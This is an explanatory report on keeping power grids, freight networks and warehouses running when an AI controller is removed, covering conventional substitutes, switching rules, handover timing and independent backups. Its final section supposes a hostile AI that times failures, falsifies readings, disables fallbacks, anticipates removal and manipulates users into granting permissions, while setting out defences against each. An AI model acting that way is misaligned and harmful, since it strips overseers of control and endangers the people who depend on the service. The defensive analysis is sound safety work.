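In the example, merging B and D saves 3 + 16 − 13 = 6 km, merging A and C saves 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 km, and merging stops on opposite sides of the depot saves nothing. Four separate trips take 58 km, so the two useful merges reduce the total to 48 km. The method also works when capacity is limited, since a van that held only two orders could still do these two trips one after the other.

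Local search starts from a complete plan, tries small changes, such as swapping two stops or moving one to another van, and keeps those that help. Swapping B and C in the nearest-stop route gives the best route. On larger problems, local search can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves. *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing* (2026) describes how the leading solvers avoid this. Hybrid genetic search (HGS) keeps a population of plans, combines parts of them and improves the results by local search. Another method removes strings of neighbouring stops and reinserts them elsewhere. PyVRP, a modern version of HGS, is open source, so a company can keep its own copy.

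Integer programming gives each possible leg of each vehicle's journey a yes-or-no variable. With 10 vans and 100 customers, there are 101 × 100 × 10 = 101,000 variables. As in unit commitment, the solver can prove how far a plan is from the cheapest possible, but it becomes very slow on large routing problems. Airlines also use integer programming to schedule crews. They list many legal work trips, each a sequence of flights, and the solver picks the cheapest set that covers every flight once.

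### How learned solvers compare

Ba and colleagues tested learned and conventional solvers on 228 benchmark problems with a single vehicle and no capacity limit. Each entry below gives the extra distance over the best known route, then the average computing time.

| Method | Under 1,000 stops | 1,000 to 10,000 stops | 10,000 to 100,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stop | 25.3%, 0.01 seconds | 26.7%, 0.3 seconds | 25.0%, 23 seconds |
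| LKH-3 (conventional) | 0.00%, 8 seconds | 0.01%, 11 minutes | 0.08%, 4.1 hours |
| L2R (learned, fast) | 5.9%, 1.6 seconds | 9.2%, 16 seconds | 8.5%, 2.6 minutes |
| DRHG (learned, slower) | 0.1%, 13 minutes | 1.5%, 48 minutes | 4.5%, 50 minutes |

The conventional solver found the shortest routes at every size. L2R was much faster on the largest problems, which would matter to a company that had to replan tens of thousands of stops within minutes. Such a company could also divide its territory into districts of a few hundred stops and solve each one conventionally in seconds, though this would add some driving near the boundaries.

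These tests put the learned solvers at a disadvantage, because most had trained on evenly scattered artificial stops and got no further training for the benchmarks. One of them, LEHD, produced routes 3.1% too long on 1,000 evenly scattered stops, but 20% too long on benchmark problems with 1,000 to 10,000 stops. A parcel company that trained a solver on years of its own deliveries could expect better results, but could also expect them to get worse when its pattern of deliveries changed suddenly.

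The choice of conventional solver matters more when there are several vehicles with limited capacity. On problems with fewer than 1,000 stops, HGS came within 0.3% of the best known cost in under two minutes. On the six largest problems, it was 7.9% above the best known cost after almost two hours, while AILS-II, a less widely used conventional method, got within 1.6% in about an hour and a half.

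*Neural Cluster First, Route Second* (2026) tests a learned method that groups customers before planning each route. Its routes were longer than those of LKH-3, a conventional solver, by 3.8% at 100 stops, 9.6% at 500 and 31% at 1,000. An older conventional method that also groups customers first produced routes about 6% longer than LKH-3's for up to 500 stops. Removing the AI therefore need not make routes noticeably longer for ordinary delivery rounds planned overnight.

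The greater risk is that the conventional solver doesn't fit the business. *JAMPR+/L2D* (2026) points out that adding new kinds of rules to HGS (such as delivery windows) or LKH-3 usually means changing the source code by hand. Google's OR-Tools accepts many kinds of rules but finds less efficient routes. A company could have an AI make the changes, as with fallback dispatch software for a grid, but would need to finish and test them before removing its AI controller.

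Solvers also fail occasionally. In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026), HGS found no valid plan in 12 of 1,080 runs, and the researchers used the valid plan they had started with instead. A delivery company could do the same with yesterday's routes. The study is mainly about routing heuristics that a language model discovered. If AI keeps improving such heuristics, conventional software will improve too, because a company can keep running the code after it removes the AI that wrote it.

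If a company had only the nearest-stop rule, its routes might be 25% longer. Drivers who spent their whole day driving could then make about 80% of their usual deliveries (1 ÷ 1.25). The loss would be smaller in practice because drivers also spend time unloading. Even this crude substitute would preserve a large share of usual deliveries, as long as the company knew where its goods and vehicles were.

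### Entering flight plans by hand

Two breakdowns in aviation, neither involving AI, show how staff cope when software fails or falls behind and they have to do work that normally depends on automation.

On 28 August 2023 Britain's main air traffic control company, NATS, lost the system that prepares flight plans for its controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points near its route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, had the same code, DVL. The system confused them, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so it shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

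The system normally processed 700 to 800 plans in a busy hour and about 900 at peak. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand at seven terminals, less than a tenth of the usual rate.

Controllers still had stored data for the next four hours of flights, but aircraft kept changing their routes, heights and speeds. NATS estimated that after about two hours, staff could no longer keep up with the changes. Its only safe option was to reduce the number of flights. It capped traffic at 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, after engineers had repaired the system. The review found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. It had very little effect on cargo, because most cargo flights operate at night.

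More staff would have helped somewhat. NATS estimated that about 200 extra people, working in shifts during the seven busiest months, could match 80% of the system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. If these staff could prevent all the losses from a similar failure, they would pay for themselves as long as one happened at least once every seven to nine years. But they would not prevent all the losses, and NATS expected so many manual entries to cause an unacceptable number of errors. The review panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified hiring on that scale.

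A different software fault hit NATS on 8 September 2026. Controllers in the centre that handles high-altitude traffic over England and Wales lost some live flight data, although they could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots. They had to arrange each aircraft's transfer to neighbouring control centres by hand, a task software normally does. To keep the workload safe, NATS again restricted traffic. It handled 6,094 flights that day, about three-quarters of the roughly 8,000 it had forecast (NATS, 2026). That total includes hours when everything worked, so the share during the failure was probably lower. The restrictions lasted six hours, according to The News International's *How a ‘millisecond’ software glitch caused six hours of chaos* (2026), but airlines needed more than two days to clear the backlog of passengers.

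### When problems arrive faster than decisions

At Southwest Airlines in December 2022, the backlog created more work. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, gave the company's account to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. A winter storm forced Southwest to cancel almost all its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Crews generally worked three-day trips, so if a crew with four flights a day missed the first day, the eight flights on the next two days would also need a new crew unless the original one could catch up.

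Southwest's crew software kept running throughout, but schedulers could not record changes as fast as they happened. Without up-to-date records, the software could not find new crews for flights. Murray (2023), writing for the pilots' union in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, reported that schedulers matched crews to aircraft with pencil and paper while crews spent hours on hold trying to reach them. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers. The airline had pilots but could not get them to the right aircraft, and it cancelled 16,700 flights.

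The union blamed years of underinvestment in technology. Southwest Airlines (2023) placed more blame on the storm, its shortage of winter equipment and poor communication between departments. Both had reasons to favour their own account, but they agreed that manual work could not keep up with the changes. The US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline. It also investigated whether the airline's schedule had been unrealistic, but closed that investigation without making a finding. Murray noted that other airlines came through the same storm with the same crew software, so owning a capable program was not enough.

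The condition for recovery is that staff make more decisions per hour than new problems arrive. Otherwise the backlog grows:

Next hour's backlog = current backlog + new problems − problems solved

In Britain in 2023, if 800 new flight plans had arrived each hour and staff had entered 60 by hand, the backlog would have grown by 740 plans an hour. At an airline, a backlog also creates new problems, because a crew still waiting for instructions misses its next flight.

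Suppose schedulers can repair 100 crew assignments an hour. Ordinary events break 40 an hour, and every ten unrepaired assignments break one more each hour. With a backlog of 500, there are 40 + 50 = 90 new problems an hour, so the backlog shrinks, slowly at first, and clears in about 19 hours. With a backlog of 700, there are 40 + 70 = 110 new problems an hour, so the backlog grows to about 1,200 over the same period. The schedulers' recoverable range ends at a backlog of 600. Above that, they keep falling behind even if the storm has passed.

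| Response to a backlog of 700 | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the full schedule with the same staff | About 1,200 after 19 hours |
| Keep the full schedule with twice the staff | Clear in just over 6 hours |
| Fly a third of the schedule with the same staff | Clear in about 10 hours |

The last row assumes that flying a third as much cuts both kinds of new problem to a third. That is somewhat optimistic, because cancelling flights also breaks their crews' assignments, as Murray reported of Southwest's cuts. Still, Southwest recovered this way, flying about 1,500 flights a day from 27 December, down from a holiday peak of about 4,000, while it moved crews and aircraft into position. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December. It has since trained extra employees to help schedulers in a crisis, and its supplier has added a function for working through a large backlog of broken crew schedules.

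Unlike Southwest, a company that chooses when to remove its AI can cut service first to prevent a backlog. It can also reduce the number of decisions its staff must make. A delivery firm whose AI adjusts routes every few minutes could plan once a day and offer customers a whole day as the delivery window. A freight broker whose AI agents handle most bookings could accept only regular customers for a week. But the remaining staff need to know how many routine cases they can handle in a day without the AI.

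### Carrying essential goods first

Triage means serving the most urgent needs first and letting the rest wait. In August 2023 NATS let some priority flights depart without one of the scarce slots, and its staff concentrated on updating the data for aircraft already in the air. A freight network could put food, fuel and medicine first. These goods mostly travel between much the same places each day, such as a supermarket's warehouse and its stores or a fuel terminal and filling stations, so planners could set fixed routes once and then deal only with exceptions.

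Suppose a region normally receives 200,000 parcels a day at changing addresses, as well as 1,500 regular deliveries to food shops, filling stations, pharmacies and hospitals. If a tenth of each need replanning and each change takes a person five minutes, the parcels require 1,667 hours of work a day, or about 208 planners on eight-hour shifts. The essential deliveries require 12.5 hours, or two planners.

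Fixed routes waste some transport. If they are 20% longer and trucks run 70% full instead of 90%, each tonne needs about 1.54 times as much trucking (1.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7). If essential goods normally take up 40% of the region's trucking, they would then take up about 62%. The fleet could provide that once it stopped carrying everything else. It might still have too few specialised vehicles, since a parcel van can't carry petrol or keep vaccines cold.

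Triage can start quickly, but it gets harder the longer it lasts. A hospital can put off buying furniture for months, but it soon needs clean linen, oxygen and spare parts for its machines. A food factory needs packaging, and the packaging factory needs plastic. After a few weeks, planners would have to restore much of the ordinary freight they had postponed.

People may also misjudge how much to order. In the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, players often respond to shortages by ordering too much and later have unwanted stock. Dai and colleagues cite a laboratory study from late 2025 in which teams of AI models ran the game at lower total cost than human teams. Written ordering rules, such as a cap based on each shop's usual sales, could prevent the worst swings in orders without AI.

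Operators can dispatch freight without AI only if they can find the goods. Many modern warehouses store items wherever there is space, so a worker without the database would have to search thousands of shelves for a box of insulin. Southwest Airlines had a similar problem when it lost track of its crews. To be able to operate without its AI, a company needs a separate, current record of what it holds and where, and a list of which customers to serve first.

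### Fleets that people cannot direct

Some AI controllers do a job that people never did and could not do. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 robots and each needs a new instruction every ten seconds. If a person took five seconds to give one, the warehouse would need 500 operators at a time, and they would constantly send robots into each other's paths. Conventional routing software is the obvious substitute, and Amazon ran very large fleets before it introduced its current AI model. If that software were also unavailable, the robots could follow simple traffic rules, such as one-way lanes, no entry to an occupied square, and no entry to a junction until the square beyond it is free.

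Such rules work badly on a crowded floor. On a one-way loop of 100 squares with 90 robots, a central controller can move all 90 at the same moment, because each robot leaves its square just as the next one arrives. Under the simple rule, a robot moves only if the square ahead is already empty, so with ten empty squares, at most ten robots can move at each step. If workers took 40 robots off the loop, the remaining 50 would soon spread out, and all of them could move at every step. The warehouse would then get 56% of the movement it had under the central controller (50 ÷ 90), five times as much as with 90 robots following the simple rule.

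The rules would have to be installed on the robots, or on a separate controller, before anyone removed the AI. A real warehouse has junctions, charging points and uneven demand, so it might get less than 56%. Workers could fetch urgent items in a building with aisles, but there may be no room to walk in one where robots move bins around a dense grid.

Self-driving trucks raise a different problem because the AI drives them as well as dispatching them. Traffic rules can direct a vehicle that can already stay in its lane and stop for a pedestrian, but they can't give it those abilities. Container ports have used driverless vehicles on marked routes since the 1990s, so conventional controls can work on closed sites where little unexpected happens. On public roads, human drivers would have to take over, which would be possible only if the trucks still had cabs and enough people were still licensed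 to drive them.

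## Switching from the AI to the substitute in time

A good substitute can still fail if it takes control too late. Until the switch, the AI keeps sending instructions, and some of their effects may be irreversible.

Suppose a region's batteries hold 4,000 MWh one afternoon. The evening will need 3,000 MWh of that, and there is no spare power to recharge them. The AI has underestimated how much the evening will need and is discharging the batteries at 1,000 MW. Only 1,000 MWh can be spared, so the handover has to finish within an hour. After two hours the batteries would hold only 2,000 MWh, and even a perfect substitute would be 1,000 MWh short that evening.

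The substitute's recoverable range in this example is any charge of at least 3,000 MWh. An alarm at 3,000 MWh would sound too late, because the batteries would keep draining while people responded. The alarm has to allow for that:

Alarm level = evening's need + discharge rate × handover time

If the handover takes half an hour, the alarm should sound at 3,000 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 3,500 MWh. Forecast errors shorten the deadline further. If the evening might need 3,300 MWh, the operators have only 42 minutes.

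### The steps of a handover

| Step | What must already exist |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Measurements and limits that do not come from the AI |
| Decide to switch | Written triggers and a person with the authority to act on them |
| Cut the AI's authority | A way to block its commands, and a safe default for each device |
| Give the substitute a correct picture | Live measurements, a current network model and a record of the AI's recent commands |
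| Stabilize the system | Spare plants and spare room on the lines |
| Continue for days | Rested staff, fuel and forecasts |

Good defaults can give staff more time to switch. If the batteries stop discharging when the AI's commands stop, their remaining charge is preserved from the third step onwards, and staff can take longer over the later steps. If the batteries instead follow their last instruction, they keep draining until the substitute sends a new one. A default that stops the discharge should reduce output gradually, so that other plants have time to take over.

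### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a well-known design for switching in time, called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system. A simple, trusted controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover it.

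Sha illustrates the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is unverified. The fast program may rearrange the list but can't add, delete or change items, and a checker then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The final answer is always correct, even if a person does the fast program's job.

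Controlling a machine is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. But engineers can often predict what state a command will put the machine in, and reject the command if the simple controller could not recover from that state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary software uses control rules from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary software can handle.

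Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, lists three conditions for a safe switch:

- The switching logic can remove the faulty controller before the system breaks a limit.
- The simple controller can control the system from that point.
- The system then stays within its limits and settles at its target.

The recoverable range consists of the conditions that meet all three requirements. It is smaller than the range of permitted conditions because some permitted conditions are so close to a limit that the substitute would take over too late to prevent a violation, just as a driver who brakes right before a wall still hits it.

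Engineers can calculate a recoverable range with a Lyapunov function, a formula that assigns a number V to each condition of the system, much like a measure of its energy. They look for a formula whose value always falls while the simple controller is running, then choose a level c so that every condition with V ≤ c is within the system's limits. A system that starts in this range can't leave it under the simple controller, because V would have to rise.

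For systems that behave roughly linearly, standard software can find the largest such region of a given shape. A national grid is much less linear, with thousands of devices that switch on and off. A region that engineers calculated for a healthy grid may also be wrong after a line fails. Foo notes that where there is no precise model, as in some chemical plants, engineers might have to find the region by experiment.

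Sha's argument for a simple backup also rests on a rough model of reliability. In simplified form, the chance that a program works over a given period is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent developing it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program works about 90% of the time. If a company divides the same effort among three equally complex programs and uses the majority result, the figure falls to 83%, even if their faults are independent. A program one-tenth as complex as the first reaches 90% with one-tenth of the effort. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a utility should build one simple fallback well before it pays for several elaborate ones.

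### Three rules for when to switch

Three studies from 2026 tested different switching rules on simulated grids. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026), several neural networks predict how well the AI's proposed action will turn out. If the predictions differ too much, conditions are probably unfamiliar to the AI, and a conventional optimization program chooses the action instead.

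In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) lets an AI do the job of automatic generation control (AGC), adjusting 48 generators every tenth of a second. Two quick checks predict the flow on each line and the frequency over the next second. Ordinary AGC takes over for that step if a line would exceed its emergency rating, or if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz or change too fast.

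*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a "shield", a program that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks any that would load a line above 98% of its limit. When the shield blocks an action, it normally leaves the grid as it is.

| Study | Test grid | How often the rule stepped in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
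| Zhang | Local network with 907 buses | 75.8% of test episodes | Removed 94% of the AI's excess penalty for broken limits in critical cases |
| Shamseldein | 140-bus model of northeastern North America | 0.78% of steps | Control error near zero, as it already was with ordinary AGC |
| Malik | 14-bus grid after a line failure | 23.6 times per run | Runs lasted 158 of 200 steps, against 50 without the shield |

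Zhang's 75.8% includes the handovers that were needed, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It comes from a threshold designed to miss 10% of the cases in which the AI did badly. When Zhang raised the allowed misses to 20%, handovers fell to 61.5% of episodes and the share of the penalty removed fell to 88%.

In a separate test of how well the method recognizes unfamiliar conditions, a setting that caught 95% of unfamiliar episodes also flagged about 6 to 8% of ordinary ones. If each episode is a day, a utility would have 21 to 29 unnecessary handovers a year. Simpler statistical detectors did about as well on that test, but Zhang's method better identified the episodes in which the AI performed worst. Zhang's reference, a conventional optimizer, broke no limits, so the main reason to prefer the AI on this network would be speed.

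In Shamseldein's main test, the checks rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's proposals, but at ten proposals a second that is still one rejection every 13 seconds, so ordinary AGC would have to run continuously to fill in. The rejection rate also depended heavily on whether the grid resembled the one used to train the AI, which had less inertia than the original model. When Shamseldein restored the original inertia, AGC took over in 99.9% of steps. It also took over in 95 to 100% of steps when a retrained version of the AI was used. The simulated grid stayed safe, but its owner would get almost no benefit from paying for the AI.

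The AI had little room to improve on ordinary AGC, which already kept the control error close to zero, and the AI's dispatch cost about 2% more. The simulation forced supply and demand to balance at every step, so the frequency could hardly deviate under any controller. The simulation also failed to produce a result for 19 of 20 line failures. Shamseldein acknowledges that the checks can't detect a voltage collapse or power swinging back and forth between regions.

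Malik's results show the limits of a shield, a rule that can only block actions. After a line failure, the shield helped a basic AI keep the grid running much longer, but the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit on average, because blocking a bad action doesn't relieve an existing overload. On the same grid without a forced failure, random actions with the shield kept the grid running for only 102 steps, compared with 164 for an AI with no shield. The best design for line failures combined the shield with a two-level AI that chose among broader strategies. It kept the grid running for all 200 steps, and the shield intervened only once in every four runs.

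None of these rules would reliably keep the batteries in the example from running down. Each five-minute discharge would overload no line and leave the frequency normal, so the checks used by Shamseldein and Malik would allow it until the batteries were nearly empty. Zhang's rule would switch only if conditions seemed unfamiliar, and its optimization program considers one step at a time, so that program might drain the batteries too. An operator would need a rule that accounts for the hours ahead, such as the alarm at 3,500 MWh.

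All three rules are designed to catch an AI's mistakes, not deliberate harm. Zhang tested false sensor readings, which generally made the neural networks disagree more, but that tests an outside attack on the AI rather than an AI that intends harm.

### Who may order the switch

A computer has to make the fastest switches, but people will usually decide whether to take an AI out of service for hours or days. They may not have all the powers they need. *Who can stop the machine*, a grant proposal for research on this problem, says that the developer, the company using the AI, the cloud provider, the vendor and the government may each hold part of the power to stop it. For instance, a dispatcher might have the legal authority but not the password, while the vendor has the password but doesn't know whether the grid can do without the AI that evening.

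Even an operator with full authority may hesitate to switch. Suppose an unnecessary switch costs $1 million, and leaving a faulty AI in charge costs $100 million. Switching is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. But an operator who switched every time the chance was just over 1% would find the AI had been working properly about 99 times in 100. Managers would see those switches as expensive mistakes, and an operator who expected to be blamed for them would wait for stronger evidence. In the battery example, that wait could use up most of the hour.

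Automatic alarms can make staff more reluctant to switch to the substitute. A program that checks the AI every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year. If 0.1% of them produce a false alarm, staff will see about 105 false alarms a year, and if the AI fails once a year, fewer than 1% of alarms will be genuine. Waiting for two alarms in a row would add a five-minute delay, but it would cut false alarms to about one a decade if they were independent. They probably would not be, since the same unusual weather could set off both.

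Companies can reduce hesitation by writing the triggers for switching in advance and promising not to punish staff who follow them. They can also let operators limit the AI without shutting it down completely, for example by taking only the batteries out of its control or by letting it advise but not act. Operators then have less to lose from a false alarm.

### Cutting the AI's authority

The AI must lose control before the substitute gains it. If both were active and detected a 400 MW shortage, each might order an extra 400 MW, creating a 400 MW surplus. Operators therefore need a device outside the AI's software, such as a gateway on the link to the power plants, that accepts commands from only one controller at a time.

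Blocking new commands from the AI may not cancel those it has already sent. A battery might already have a timetable for the next six hours, and a power station might be halfway through starting up. Staff need a separate record of these commands so that the substitute can cancel some and plan around the rest.

### Keeping the substitute ready

How soon the substitute can take over depends largely on the kind of standby. The times below are rough guides.

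| Standby | Time to take over | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Runs continuously beside the AI | Seconds | It shares a fault or bad data with the AI |
| Installed, but staff must start it | Minutes to hours | Its settings or network model are out of date |
| Staff must reinstall it | Days or longer | The software, licence, computers or expertise are missing |

In the battery example, a program that needs 45 minutes to start and load its data leaves 15 minutes for everything else. Reinstalling software would take far too long, although it might be acceptable for a freight company's network planning, which can wait a week.

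Conventional AGC responds partly to accumulated error. If a standby copy keeps adding up errors for hours while its commands have no effect, it could order a very large correction when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the standby track the plants' actual outputs, so that its first command is close to what the plants are already doing.

Running a standby also uses computing power, which can be scarce in small devices. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a way to save some of it by switching between backup controllers that run at different speeds. The aim is to keep the safe range as large as possible while still recovering in time.

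Once the substitute has control, it should first make the system easier to run, even if that costs more. On a grid, it would bring the frequency back to normal, start spare plants and reduce the flow on heavily loaded lines. It can look for the cheapest dispatch later, once staff have confirmed that the measurements and the network model are right.

### The two-hour rule for backup control centres

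North American grid companies must already prepare for one kind of handover. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, a reliability standard that FERC has approved, applies when a main control centre stops working, for example because of a fire. Each company must have a plan to get its backup fully working within two hours. The plan must specify who decides to use the backup and how staff will manage risks to the grid during the switch.

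The main centre and the backup must not depend on each other. Once a year, the company has to test the plan, measure how long the move takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. It must also update the plan within 60 days of any change to its required contents.

These are useful precedents for removing an AI because they cover authority, speed, independence and practice. But a company could satisfy them while running the same AI in both centres, and then neither centre could operate without it. Britain's air traffic backup had the same weakness in 2023.

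Two hours can also be too long. In the battery example, a company that used the full two hours would fall 1,000 MWh short of the evening's demand unless it stopped the discharge during the move. A rule for AI controllers would need a deadline for each function, based on how quickly the system could reach a state from which the substitute could not recover it.

### Proving 72 hours without AI

One AI safety proposal would require operators of critical infrastructure to prove they can run for 72 hours without AI. Its most detailed version is for chemical plants. Console operators could declare an AI emergency if certain triggers occurred, without waiting for the AI team. Shift supervisors would decide how long to keep the AI off, and security staff would investigate but could not veto urgent safety decisions. The plant would set a target time for regaining stable manual control, such as 30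 minutes, and test it in drills. After an emergency, the AI would return only as an adviser, while people ran the plant and compared its advice with their own decisions.

*Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* makes the related proposal that regulators should require AI service providers to have fallbacks, so that people can switch off a dangerous AI without too much disruption. It cites the rule that hospitals must have backup power. Its initial suggestion for the fallback is a weaker but trustworthy AI system. The author had spent only about 15 hours on the subject and reports not being confident in the ideas. A weaker AI might be a good fallback for office work, but on a power grid it could have the same faults as the stronger one, and conventional software is easier to check.

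The direct cost of a 72-hour test could be modest. In the earlier example of a 30,000 MW grid, hourly human dispatch added $360,000 a day, so three days would cost about $1.1 million. If customers paid for one test a year, that would add about 0.4 cents per megawatt-hour. Keeping enough people trained could cost more, since twenty extra dispatchers at $200,000 each would add $4 million a year.

The test might also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If it added a 0.1% chance of a blackout costing $1 billion, the expected loss would be another $1 million. A company could reduce the risk by testing one region at a time in mild weather, but success on a quiet spring weekend would be weak evidence that the substitute would work on a winter evening. The 72-hour duration is also somewhat arbitrary. It is long enough to expose problems with shift changes and tired staff, but finding out what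 is wrong with an AI, or replacing it, could take weeks.

There is little public evidence that any grid or freight company has run such a test. The chemical-plant proposal relies on an imagined exercise in which staff expect to stabilize a distillation column within 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer. NERC's mandatory test lasts two hours, compared with the proposed 72, and does not require anyone to switch off AI.

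Real failures provide more experience, but seldom of the right kind. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 losses of control-room functions that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019. These outages were usually short and were handled by staff who still ran the grid every day. A company that wanted better evidence could turn its AI off for two hours, then for a full shift, then for a day, and try 72 hours only if the shorter tests went well.

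## When the AI being removed is hostile

Most of the evidence on how well substitutes perform comes from accidents, such as an expired licence stopping a control room's software. But a hostile AI controller, meaning one that deliberately acts against the people who rely on it, could time a failure for a cold evening and obstruct the engineers who come to fix it.

A hostile AI could time every failure for the hours when the grid is under the most strain, which is enough to make the record of accidents less reassuring. None of the 220 control-room failures that NERC studied from 2018 to 2020 cut off any customers. But if a grid is under severe strain for 50 hours a year, or 0.6% of the time, only one or two of 220 failures at random times would fall in those hours. The record is therefore good evidence mainly about ordinary hours.

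Accidents are still a fair guide to what a substitute can do once it has control and accurate measurements. A dispatcher can make about as many phone calls an hour whether the AI has broken down or turned hostile. Hostility mainly affects whether the substitute gets control and accurate measurements at all. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, advises companies to plan for a breach by assuming that their control system is actively working against safe operation.

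### What a hostile controller could do

An AI that could choose when to act would probably wait until reserves were low or key staff were away. Governors and local relays are the first protection, because they respond at any hour without instructions. Operators could also act first and remove the AI on a mild day with plenty of spare capacity. An AI that reads staff emails and shift plans might anticipate this, so operators would have to plan on paper or in person. Frequent drills would also make it harder for the AI to tell a real removal from a rehearsal.

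The AI could also misreport conditions, showing operators a healthy grid while lines overheated. To detect this, operators need measurements that reach them without passing through the AI. A cheap meter plugged into an office socket is enough to check the frequency, but checking the flow on each line requires separate meters at a sample of points. If the AI falsified 20 of 1,000 readings and operators checked 100 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The AI must not know which 100 they check, or it could falsify only the others.

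If the AI damaged equipment, the power could stay off much longer than if it had only switched the equipment off. Local relays can prevent much of this damage, but only if the AI can't change their settings. The simplest rule is to require a person to be at the relay to change them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. A dispatch AI has to set the output of power plants but doesn't need to change relay settings. Stix and colleagues also warn that a highly advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions.

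Finally, the AI could disable the substitute before anyone tried to use it. A company can guard against this by keeping offline copies of the fallback software, the network model and the device settings. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, recommends locking such copies away. It also recommends recording a digital fingerprint of each software installer so that staff can later check it for changes. Copies made while the AI was in charge may already contain its changes, so the company should keep older ones as well.

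The substitute also needs a separate network, and staff need a way to talk that doesn't depend on the AI. Even then, a dispatcher may not know who is calling. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), free tools can convincingly copy a person's voice from a few minutes of audio. Dispatchers and plant operators would need to use code words, or hang up and call back on a known line.

### What the substitute and the AI may share

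A substitute is independent if it would keep working after the AI had done everything it could to stop the substitute and people had shut down everything the AI runs on. Any of the following could prevent a substitute from being independent.

| Shared item | What could go wrong | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The substitute acts on false measurements | Some meters that report directly to staff |
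| Credentials | The AI locks staff out of the substitute | Separate accounts and physical keys |
| Network | Cutting off the AI also cuts off the substitute | A second network, with radio or telephone as a last resort |
| Vendor | One bad update disables both | A different supplier, or a copy that the company controls |
| Cloud host | Shutting down the AI's servers stops the substitute | Computers on the company's own site |
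| Maintenance staff | The people who could repair the substitute are busy with the AI, or can't work without it | A few people who maintain only the substitute, with their own tools |

Adding backups does little good if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose a utility's backup dispatch program has a 5% chance of failing when needed, and staff log in to it through a server that has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that the backup is unavailable is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

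If the utility adds an identical second program on the same login server, the chance that neither is available is 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.05²) = 10.2%. If the second program has its own login server, the chance is 0.145² = 2.1%. The second program costs about the same either way, but sharing the server removes most of its benefit.

These figures apply only if the server fails by chance. A hostile AI that controlled the server would make it fail exactly when staff needed it, and ten backups that depended on it would then be no more useful than one.

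### One AI and many operators

In an emergency, electricity companies normally count on neighbouring companies for power, information and repair crews. This help disappears if the same AI model runs all the companies and turns hostile everywhere at once.

In a hypothetical group of ten utilities, each has 20 crews able to work substations by hand but would need 100 if it lost remote control. If only one utility loses remote control, the other nine can make up the difference by lending about nine crews each. If all ten lose it, they need 1,000 crews and have 200, so each has only a fifth of what it needs.

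In 2024, an accidental fault in one update from the security company CrowdStrike led airlines to stop flights, hospitals to cancel operations and banks to stop processing transactions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the damage at more than $5 billion. Neighbouring utilities could reduce the risk of one supplier's fault disrupting them all by choosing different AI suppliers, though two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company or build their products on the same underlying model. The utilities could also agree never to install an update on the same day.

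### Attacks on the grid in Ukraine

The closest evidence of how a hostile AI might behave comes from attacks by people. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within about half an hour. They opened breakers, the large switches that connect power lines, at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one company, operators watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

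The attackers had also prepared to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with calls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. Power was back within six hours. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely.

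The substitute was slow and needed a lot of labour, but most importantly, no remote attacker could stop an engineer from closing a breaker by hand. E-ISAC and SANS rate the outage as small for a national grid because it affected few of the country's customers and ended soon. They judge that the attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, whereas an AI controller would have been inside for as long as it had been in service.

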